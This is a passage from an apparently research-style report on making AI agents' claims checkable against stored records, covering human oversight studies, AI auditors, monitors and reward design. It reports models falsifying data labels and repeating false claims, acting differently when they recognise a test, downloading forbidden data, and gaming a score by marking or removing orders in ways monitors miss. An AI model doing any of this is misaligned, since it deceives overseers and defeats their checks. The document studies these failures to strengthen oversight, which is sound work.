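An agent can analyse even a single run in many ways. The payments agent could count failed payments or add up their value. It could include or exclude payments that succeeded on a second attempt, and it could compare the day with the day before, the same day last week or the monthly average. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 analyses of the same file. If the agent tries all 12 and reports the most reassuring one, a list of runs will show only one download, not the 12 analyses.

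Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering a trial's main outcome and method of analysis before they collect the data. An agent can do the same thing in a few lines:

```
question:   did more payments fail than usual on 30 November?
data:       all payments on 30 November and on the previous 30 days
measure:    failed payments / all payments
retries:    count as failed only if no retry succeeded
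alarm if:   the rate is more than twice the 30-day average
```

The client should save the plan, with its hash and the time, before the agent makes its first request for data. The order matters more for agents than for people. A medical trial takes years, so researchers can't easily run it, look at the outcome and then write the plan. An agent could run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon and then register its favourite as the plan. The record can rule this out only if the agent couldn't have got the data another way, such as by seeing the same payments in an earlier session.

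Plans shouldn't be too rigid, however. An agent that discovers the limit of 200 payments halfway through its work should download the rest, even if the plan was to make one request. A good rule is to allow any change as long as the agent explains it in the report and, where still possible, also gives the result of the original analysis. The overseer then has to judge whether each change was reasonable, so the plan reduces the judgement involved but doesn't remove it.

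A plan also can't fix a bad measurement. If "paid" means only that the bank accepted a request, an agent that follows the plan above will still compute a rate that leaves out every payment the bank later returned.

### Accurate measurements of the wrong thing

InnovationEval also shows how much a conclusion can depend on how results are measured. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO had. But the technique made training much slower, and a developer who pays for computing time cares about the result per hour. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. A reader who saw only the 35% would think Sol had got more than twice as far as it did on the second comparison.

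A comparison can mislead even when both scores are correct. In part of the molecule task, *Agentic Optimization* gave the agents a head start by including molecules already known to act on the protein. The agents' runs with this head start did better than every run without it on both measures of quality. A report could have compared these results with those of conventional algorithms that started from nothing, and credited the agents with the difference. The researchers avoided this by giving the conventional algorithms the same head start. They attribute the improvement to the known molecules, not to the agents' decisions. The agents' advantage over algorithms with the same head start was much less clear, and on one of the two measures no agent did significantly better than the best conventional algorithm.

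Safety tests have a version of this problem that is harder to fix. A company may want to know how often a model misbehaves in normal use, but it can only count how often the model misbehaves in a test, and the two rates may differ if the model recognises the test. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it much like tests it has already seen in training.

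Anyone with the transcripts could recount the misbehaviour and get exactly Apollo's numbers. But recounting wouldn't show whether the model would have done the same things if it hadn't suspected a test, which is the question Apollo raises. An overseer can ask a simpler version of this question about any report: would this number have been different if the conclusion were false? The count of failures in the first 200 payments would probably have been 7 whether the update at ten o'clock was good or bad, because most of those customers had paid before it.

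### When the source is wrong before anyone reads it

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described an extreme form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The camera would work and the footage would be unedited, but the owner would still see a diamond. The owner might reward the AI for a plan that ends this way.

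An overseer who opened the stored video would confirm that it shows a diamond. Christiano and colleagues point out that the AI might know the diamond is gone, because it would need to understand the vault to predict what the camera will show. Re-derivation doesn't attempt to solve the problem they pose, which is how to train a model to report what it knows in such a case rather than what a person watching the screen would believe.

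An agent can also alter the source data itself. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked on a simulated study of the welfare of AI models. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. If another agent had computed an average from those labels, the overseer could have reproduced the average from the same false data. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Apollo's caution about models that recognise a test also applies to these low rates.

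The record of file changes can show that an agent created or edited a file before someone used it as evidence. The overseer can then go back to the version from before the agent's first edit, or have a person relabel a random sample. If 10% of the labels are false, the probability that a sample of 50 includes at least one false label is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If only 1% are false, the probability falls to about 39%, so the sample should be larger when a few wrong labels could change the conclusion.

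When the error lies outside the record, the overseer needs a second source that the same fault or person could not have affected, like the second thermometer in the cold-storage room. The owner of the diamond could weigh the pedestal or open the vault. For the payments, a second download from the payment service would contain the same bug, but the bank's statement would not. The statement would still omit any customer who gave up before the payment reached the bank.

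## How much reproducible evidence helps human overseers

The argument's fifth premise is that someone checks the evidence, even when the check is as quick as spending a minute counting the failed payments in `payments.csv`. In the experiments closest to this question, people receive an agent's answer with some evidence, and researchers measure how many wrong answers they catch. This task is harder than recomputing one number, so the experiments show how people respond to evidence but do not directly test re-derivation.

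### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, runs code and edits files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's normal display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the log when it showed that the agent had put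 three items in a shopping cart, but the cart in the browser had only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants could also open the full log.

| Display | What it showed | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
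| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |

Each display came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences may be due to the tasks.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had worked sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But sensible steps can still produce a wrong answer. In the aquarium task, a careful person would look up both prices, multiply the ticket price by four visits and subtract, but the answer is wrong if one of the prices is a guess. A flowchart of those steps would not show the error. Other participants were reassured by the presence of evidence. One accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

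For the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original log and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original log | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
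| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, corrected slightly for small samples. Here the new display cut the average time by 41 seconds and the spread was about 62 seconds, which gives −0.65 after the correction.

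The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct verdicts were on right answers, which participants had sometimes rejected when they used the original log. The new display therefore seems to have helped people reject errors faster but not find more of them, and it left them more confident about the errors they missed.

The checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Ticks that a parser produced from the raw output would be better evidence, but the study did not include any.

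Samples this small can show what mistakes people make, but not how often they make them. The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the saving could be due to chance. With 24 wrong answers per display, the 95% interval for a difference in the share caught extends about 28 percentage points either way, so a considerably better display could easily have looked no better in this study. The researchers would have needed about 375 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in that share from 54% to 64%. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

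### Why people skip checks

People are more likely to look at evidence when it is in front of them. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), only 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked the links an AI system gave them. In its own fact-checking study, which put the source documents in the task interface, about two thirds of participants opened all of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appears to report the same study in more detail. Of 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants still followed it about 36% of the time, which researchers call overreliance.

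People may also become more suspicious without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that splits an AI system's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which ones the papers support. Twenty-six researchers each edited AI-written text, once with this display and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less after using the display, but they didn't change its text any more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time and the effort of checking.

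Showing people less evidence is one way to reduce the effort of checking it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that runs averaged 12 steps, of which only about three mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the relevant web pages and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake and correct the search on the same page.

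In a study with 14 people, HANSEL significantly reduced the time and effort participants spent on tasks they completed correctly. But it misses about one in seven relevant pages, and a live page may have changed since the agent saw it, so the overseer still needs the stored copy.

Skipping a check can be a reasonable decision. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. In its experiments, people relied less on wrong advice when correct answers earned a bonus, and more when the explanation was hard to understand.

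Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being false, and acting on it if it is false would cost the company $200. A check that always finds the error is then worth $10 on average. If the overseer's time costs $60 an hour, a one-minute text search costs $1 and is worth doing, while a ten-minute check costs $10 and only breaks even. Designs that make re-derivation quick therefore save time and also make it worthwhile to check claims that an overseer would otherwise have accepted unchecked.

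An interface can also make it slightly harder to accept the agent's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment with 199 people that used "cognitive forcing functions", such as asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. These reduced overreliance where explanations had not, but people liked the most effective ones least. For the payments report, the interface could hide the agent's count of seven until the overseer had entered their own count from the file. Counting independently checks more than looking for evidence of a number they have already seen.

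### Eight researchers and a paper with 36 errors

An overseer can also delegate the search to another AI model. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. A separate model, called an audit agent, answers a scientist's questions about the work and can read these files but not change them.

Queen and colleagues first tested the auditor without human participants. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this five times with different selections. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as the auditor, found the altered claims with an F1 score of 96.5% when it had access to the research files and 26.8% when it had only the report. Because the auditor and the claims were the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that access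 to the files made the difference.

They then gave eight machine-learning researchers one hour each to review a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's protein projects. The team had inserted 36 errors into the paper, leaving out any that were too obvious or that nobody could be expected to find in an hour. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the record and an audit agent.

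| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported by the whole group | 21 | 33 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Queen and colleagues report that 42.4% of the problems people reported with the audit agent matched an inserted error, compared with 4.8% without it. People found 3.50 inserted errors each with the agent and 0.25 without it. The paper describes these improvements as "nine times" and "14x", respectively.

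Both ratios depend on the single error that the group without the audit agent found. If one more person in that group had found an error, the second ratio would have been 7 instead of 14. The reviewers with an audit agent clearly did better, but each still found only about a tenth of the inserted errors. The 19 problems they reported that matched no inserted error were not necessarily false alarms, since the paper may have had other errors.

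This comparison doesn't separate the value of the record from the value of the AI assistant, because the four reviewers with only the paper and code were not allowed to use AI tools. An assistant alone might have helped them just as much, or the record might not have helped them without an assistant. Testing this would require two more groups, one with the assistant but no record and one with the record but no assistant. The automated experiment doesn't answer the question either, because its report-only condition removed all the research files, whereas all eight reviewers had the code.

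The audit agent also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for the protein project despite an instruction not to. The auditor identified the round of work in which this happened, and the researchers returned to an earlier saved state, blocked the source and reran the later rounds.

### Finding evidence in a large record

A complete record can still be hard to search. Queen and colleagues gave the same auditor the files from two other research systems, and it found fewer of the altered claims. In one case, a report's data coverage figure had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file instead of giving the true value. In another case, someone had removed a warning that the agent used the same data to choose its model and to test it. The evidence was scattered across several experiments, and all three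 auditors missed the change.

In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of organisation more directly. Their system, QuantHarness, develops trading strategies and saves the files from each stage. They gave GPT-5.5 three versions of 44 records and asked it to find 12 or 13 items in each, such as the test report and the code that a reviewer had approved. An item counted only if the model gave its exact location and the correct hash.

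| What the auditor received | Evidence found |
|---|---|
| All the files, with descriptive names, links and an index | 100.0% |
| The same files, with numbers for names and no links or index | 43.2% |
| Only the final files | 27.6% |

The first two versions contained identical files, so when the model failed with the unorganised files, it had missed evidence that was there. But only the organised version let the auditor look up several items in one tool call, and the auditor could make at most 12 calls per record. With more calls, it might have found most of the evidence in the unorganised files too. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of names, links, an index and a faster search tool.

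The auditor was a model, and a person would face different limits. Nobody would stop a human reviewer after 12 searches, but the reviewer might give up sooner. Some organisation costs almost nothing. The client could name each file after the tool and the time of the call, and add a line for each one to an index:

```
0041  10:02  payments  30 Nov  ok     payments-0041.csv
0042  10:03  refunds   30 Nov  error  refunds-0042.txt
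```

An overseer reading this index would find the right payments file at once and would see a failed request that the report might not mention. A fixed program can write such an index without judgement, but grouping steps by purpose, as LEDGER does, requires a model, which may group them wrongly.

### Choosing which claims to check

An overseer who can't check everything has to choose. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and five are false. If the overseer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

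1 − C(100 − *n*, 5) / C(100, 5),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all five false claims are among those the overseer didn't check. For ten checks, it is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58,

so the chance of finding at least one is 42%.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one of five false claims | Chance of finding a single false claim |
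|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |

If five of a report's 100 claims are false, an overseer has to check 45 claims at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. That takes under an hour at one minute per check, but a full working day at ten. The overseer will on average find only two or three of the five false claims, and the chance of finding them all is under 2%. Checking a small sample is therefore much more useful for exposing a careless report than for correcting a good one. Even if 25 of the 100 claims were false, ten checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time, so ten clean checks don't rule out a report with many false claims.

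These calculations assume that each check always detects a false claim. They also require a random choice, which the overseer should make after the agent has submitted its report. With the claims in a file, one per line, this Linux command picks ten:

```
shuf -n 10 claims.txt
```

The overseer can do better than random sampling if something indicates which claims are doubtful. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between agents as that indicator. The system extracts 133 pieces of information from reports of prostate cancer trials. One agent reads the whole document, including the figures, and another searches the text. A person reviews the values the agents disagree on and any that a verifier could not confirm on the cited page. The verifier runs on the same language model as the agents.

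This sent 15.6% of the values to review. Of those values, 27% were wrong, and they accounted for 40% of all errors. If the reviewer corrected every one, accuracy would rise from 91.70% to 95.22%. Reviewing the same number of values at random would raise it only to 93.00%. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes, so these gains are upper limits. EviSearch makes the reviewer's job easier by opening the document at the cited page and highlighting the value.

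The other 60% of the errors were in values that EviSearch did not send to review, often because both agents had made the same mistake or found nothing. An overseer should therefore check some of the unflagged claims too. Suppose a similar method flags 16 of the 100 claims, including two of the five false ones. If the overseer checks all 16 and a random ten of the rest, they will find those two false claims and have a 32% chance of finding at least one more. On average, they will find about 2.4 false claims, compared with 1.3 if they check 26 of the 100 claims at random.

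Random checks can also deter false claims. Suppose an overseer checks ten of a report's 100 claims and rejects the whole report if any of the ten is false. The chance of rejection rises from 10% with one false claim to 42% with five. But a deployed model usually has no memory of earlier rejections, so the deterrent is more likely to work through the company that supplies the agent, which could lose a customer. If an agent does anticipate checks, more auditing may also lead it to conceal more.

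The few claims that a decision depends on deserve a check every time. In the payments report, those are the number of failures and the total. Checking only these would make the checks predictable, so the random sample is still useful for the other claims.

### Checking an AI auditor

An AI auditor is also an agent, so the overseer should be able to reproduce its findings too. If the auditor writes "the paper reports 400 rounds of training, but the log shows 320" and gives the file and line, the overseer can open the log and check in seconds. If it writes only "the training details are unreliable", the overseer has to repeat the search or trust the auditor.

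Auditors sometimes raise false alarms. In Queen and colleagues' study, an audit agent told a reviewer that the paper contained a numerical error. The reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the auditor withdrew its claim after recognising that the two numbers measured different things. EviSearch has a similar weakness. When Ahuja and colleagues tried deleting values that its verifier could not confirm, 53% of the deleted values were correct. An auditor's objection is a good reason to check the source, but not to delete the claim.

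False alarms become more of a problem when errors are rare. In Queen and colleagues' automated test, half of the claims were false. If the auditor's misses and false alarms were equally common, an F1 score of 96.5% would mean that the auditor caught 96.5% of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the true ones. In a report with five false claims among 100, it would flag about 4.8 false claims and 3.3 true ones, so about 40% of its objections would be wrong. Checking eight objections is still much less work than checking 45 random claims. But the burden grows with scale, and Jarmak points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms from a million harmless actions.

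A verdict that a report contains no errors is harder to check than an objection, since no single file can confirm it. The auditor can list the file, line and value it used to approve each claim. A fixed program can then confirm that each value appears at the listed location, and a person can review a random sample to see whether the values support the claims. Jarmak recommends sampling unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, because reviewing only flagged cases would not reveal what the auditor missed.

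Auditors that run new analyses need to keep their own record. Queen and colleagues have two kinds of audit agent. One can only read the files, so all its claims should refer to existing evidence. The other can rerun an analysis or try a new one, and writes its results to a separate folder so that nobody confuses them with the original work. If it reports that it reproduced a result, the overseer needs its code and raw output to check that claim, just as they needed those of the agent being audited.

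## Scoring and training agents on reproducible evidence

An overseer who checks one report learns whether to rely on it. Checking many of an agent's reports in the same way gives the agent a score, which a company can use to choose between agents and a developer can use as a reward in training. The choice of score matters most in training, because an agent tends to learn whatever raises the score, whether or not that makes its reports better.

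### Five separate measures

Suppose the payments company asks for eight results about November, and the agent's report makes 20 claims about what the payment service returned. Someone checks every claim against the record.

| Measure | What the checker counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Claims whose value the checker gets again from the cited output | 17 of 19 (89%), with one undecided |
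| Right source | Re-derived claims that cite the right month, metric and run | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Coverage of required results | Required results that the report gives correctly | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Disclosure | Missing required results that the report admits are missing | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Human time | Median time per check, including checks that find an error | 70 seconds |

The first two measures differ because a misattributed claim, such as April's count reported as May's, can still be re-derived. The four percentages average about 76%, but the company couldn't tell from that average whether to worry about wrong months or missing results.

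Researchers have already measured some of these things separately. Smyth and colleagues counted how often agents disclosed an incomplete review, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numbers to their sources, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues timed people as they rejected wrong answers. Using all five measures on the same reports is still a proposal.

The undecided claim cites an output that the client failed to save, so the checker can't mark it true or false. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes a system that records such cases separately. It tests agents on simulated business tasks, such as refunds, and records whether each agent met its obligations, violated them, or left the question unresolved. Of 30 completed runs, 23 met their obligations, two violated them, and five stayed unresolved because the agent had asked for a clarification that never came. Gao reports the success rate among decided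 runs (23 of 25, or 92%), the share of runs that were decided (25 of 30), and the possible range for the success rate across all 30 runs, from 77% if the five unresolved runs count as failures to 93% if they count as successes.

Treating missing evidence as failure can badly distort a score. In a separate experiment, Gao took 192 runs in which agents handled customers' returns and hid the fields that a simple checker needed. The checker marked all 192 as failures, although the agents had completed the return correctly in 187. A second checker, which first tested whether the evidence was complete, marked all 192 as unresolved.

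### A test with planted errors and honest failures

A good test would show whether an independent person can find an agent's errors without rejecting its honest work. The design proposed below mostly combines parts that researchers have tried separately.

1. The organiser writes the list of required results before the agent starts.
2. The client saves the raw outputs as the agent works, and the organiser seals a copy, with its hashes, before anyone reads the report.
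3. The organiser makes copies of some reports and plants errors in them, such as a wrong count, a correct count for the wrong month, or a deleted mention of a failed call.
4. People who had no part in building the agent check the reports with a text search, a spreadsheet and a hash utility. They don't know which reports contain planted errors.
5. Some of them get only the report, and others get the report and the record.
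6. Among the reports are some from runs in which the agent failed at its task but described its work accurately.

The organiser should plant faults in the evidence as well as in the reports. Gao made 48 altered copies of the evidence from agent runs and tested whether software would still accept them. A check that compared only hashes accepted 36. The files in those 36 were intact, but they no longer matched the task, settings or run they were supposed to support. A fuller check of those details rejected all 48. For the payments, the equivalent fault would be an unaltered export from the wrong day.

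Step 6 provides the controls. A checker who rejects every report will find all the planted errors, so the test also has to count false alarms on honest reports. It needs many honest reports to do this. If a checker raises no false alarms on 35 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 73 honest reports with no false alarms.

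Agents may also behave differently if they recognise the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, but an organiser could reasonably respond by mixing test tasks in with ordinary ones.

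The same post shows why the checkers need the files. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. Skimming the runs and going by the model's own descriptions, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers Fable gave for its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, enough to change what the solutions did.

### What monitors made of the log

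Honest failures are difficult control cases because they can look exactly like cheating. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether AI monitors can tell the two apart. In the test, an agent has to match customer orders with delivery records, and it sees a score, the share of submitted orders it has marked complete. The agent can raise this score dishonestly by marking unfinished orders complete or by removing them from the submission.

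Three scripted runs with six orders show the problem:

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders it got right | Score after undoing any manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Finished three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Finished three orders and removed the other three | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column separates them. A program replays the run, restores any removed orders or clears any unsupported marks, and recomputes the score. The score falls only if the manipulation had raised it. These labels describe behaviour, so they can't show whether an agent cheated on purpose or was confused.

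Kezendirane defined three sets of evidence for the monitors: the task and the agent's final report, the same with the complete log, and the log with an added list of changes that a program derived from it. The published results cover only the second and third, so they don't measure how much the log adds to the report. The scripted runs suggest why a report alone would be weak evidence. The agent that removed three orders wrote a report that was literally true, while the agent that made honest mistakes overstated its accuracy, so a monitor with only the reports could easily suspect the wrong agent.

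With the log, the monitors judged 60 runs by a small Llama model. The agent had attempted one of the two manipulations in 14 of these runs, and 35 were honest failures. The table shows the results when both monitors had the same instructions.

| Monitor | With the log: manipulations caught | With the log: honest failures flagged | With the added list: manipulations caught | With the added list: honest failures flagged |
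|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 14 | 10 of 35 | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

The added list showed almost explicitly which orders the agent had removed or marked too early, yet it doubled the small monitor's false alarms and made Gemini miss more manipulations. Gemini did somewhat better with other instructions, catching 11 of 14 manipulations with the log and 9 with the list. All these rates are uncertain because there were only 14 manipulations. A fixed program with two rules, one for each type of manipulation, caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure.

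In 25 scripted runs, the agent used a manipulation that no rule covered. It added orders that weren't part of the task and completed those. An agent that has finished two of four required orders, for example, can raise its score from 50% to 67% by completing two extra ones. The rules flagged none of the 25 runs. Gemini, which judged each run four times, also flagged none, although 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work. The small Llama monitor, given the log, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 honest failures, but every explanation it gave for those flags included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. An overseer who checked that claim against the log would find it false and might then dismiss a correct alarm.

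### A reward that pays only above 80% confidence

A developer who trains an agent on such checks has to decide how to score each result. Many tests give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that this kind of scoring is one reason language models make things up.

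Suppose instead that a program checks each claim against the record, and the agent gets

- +1 for a claim that re-derives,
- −4 for a claim that doesn't,
- 0 for admitting a gap.

If the chance that a claim will re-derive is *p*, the average reward for stating it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4.

This is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.8.

| Chance that the claim re-derives | Average reward for stating it | Better choice |
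|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | Admit the gap |
| 70% | −0.5 | Admit the gap |
| 80% | 0 | Either |
| 90% | +0.5 | State the claim |
| 99% | +0.95 | State the claim |

With a penalty of *c* instead of 4, the threshold is *c* / (1 + *c*), so a penalty of 1 gives 50% and a penalty of 19 gives 95%. The developer can set the penalty according to how much harm a false claim would do.

The agent doesn't need a numerical estimate of its confidence for this to work. Training strengthens behaviour that scores higher on average, so the agent should come to state the kinds of claims that re-derive more than four times in five. If the agent is only 70% sure of a count because it read a long list hours ago, it can also search the stored file again, which might raise the chance to 99%. The search is worthwhile if it lowers the agent's score by less than 0.95 points, so the reward encourages the agent to recheck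 its claims before reporting them.

A person can't check every claim, and this creates a trap. Suppose someone checks one claim in ten and the developer gives +1 for each unchecked claim. A completely invented claim then earns, on average,

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5.

The developer can avoid this by scoring unchecked claims as 0. This divides every average by ten but leaves the threshold at 80%.

### Adding a list of required results

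Even with a perfect checker, this reward has two faults. Trivial claims earn as much as useful ones, so an agent could fill its report with statements such as "line 1 of the file contains payment P-0001" and collect a point for each. An agent that leaves out a bad result also gets the same 0 as one that admits the gap.

A list of required results repairs both. For the payments on 30 November, it might ask for the total number of payments the service held, the number the agent examined, the number that failed, the period the data covers, and the number of failed requests. The rules become:

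| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a required result that re-derives from the right source | +1 |
| Gives a required result that is false or comes from the wrong source | −4 |
| Admits that a required result is missing | 0 |
| Leaves out a required result without saying so | −1 |
| Makes any other claim | 0 if it re-derives, −4 if not |

The penalty for silence can be small because admitting the gap is free. Five possible reports show the effect:

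| Report | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| 40 true but trivial claims and no required results | +40 | −5 |
| Three correct results, with two missing and unmentioned | +3 | +1 |
| Three correct results and two admitted gaps | +3 | +3 |
| Four correct results and one false one | 0 | 0 |
| Five admitted gaps | 0 | 0 |

The agent could invent an excuse for a gap, such as a timeout that never happened. An excuse is a claim about the record, so under the last rule the agent loses 4 points if the record contradicts it. The agent needs a standard way to declare a gap, and a status line like the one Sethi and colleagues tested would work.

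The list also gives the agent no reason to report something nobody asked about. If it finds a second payment system with forty more failures, mentioning it earns 0. A person could award points for useful surprises, but the agent might then learn to report what impresses that person. All of these rules are illustrative, and neither Sethi and colleagues nor DREAMS, which also requires named results, tested a reward of this kind.

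### Earlier training for checkable answers

Developers have used different rewards to train models to give answers that are easier to check. GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, supported its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. Human raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and DeepMind used their preferences as the reward. Raters found the answers good 80% of the time on a selection of factual questions and 67% on a selection that called for longer explanations. When the model skipped the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. DeepMind warned that a claim with a supporting quotation can still be false, because the page may be wrong.

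OpenAI's 2024 work on prover–verifier games used school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. OpenAI also found that rewarding only correct answers could make solutions harder for people to follow.

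In December 2025, OpenAI published a method it called confessions. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, it wrote a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for this account depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating did not reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly. A model graded the confessions, so the results may depend on the judge, as the pass rates for AI-written research papers did.

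All three methods were tested, but none rewarded a model for claims that a person could re-derive from stored tool outputs. GopherCite comes closest, since anyone with the page can search it for the quotation. A confession is another statement by the model, so an overseer would still need the record to confirm it.

### Fake citations and the reward for looking well sourced

A reward for evidence can go wrong if nobody checks whether the evidence is real. Naboulsi investigated whether such unchecked rewards explain why language models invent citations. Naboulsi registered predictions before querying any model, then put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open-weight models, drawn from successive training stages of three model families. The base models were trained only to continue text, while the later "post-trained" versions were also trained to follow instructions.

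Changing only the prompt had a large effect. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| A request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

When a third prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of answers, so length alone does not explain the effect of asking for citations. The base models' rates were low partly because those models often ignored the request and cited nothing. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations.

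On questions whose real sources are obscure, where an honest answer exists but is hard to recall, the rate of invention rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. It rose about as much on other questions, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest on questions with obscure sources. The prediction failed again with 15 models.

The timing also complicates the explanation, because most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The odds of an invented citation were about 10 times the base models' odds after that stage and 17 times after each of the next two stages. Imitation may have taught the models that good answers have references, and later rewards may have added to this effect.

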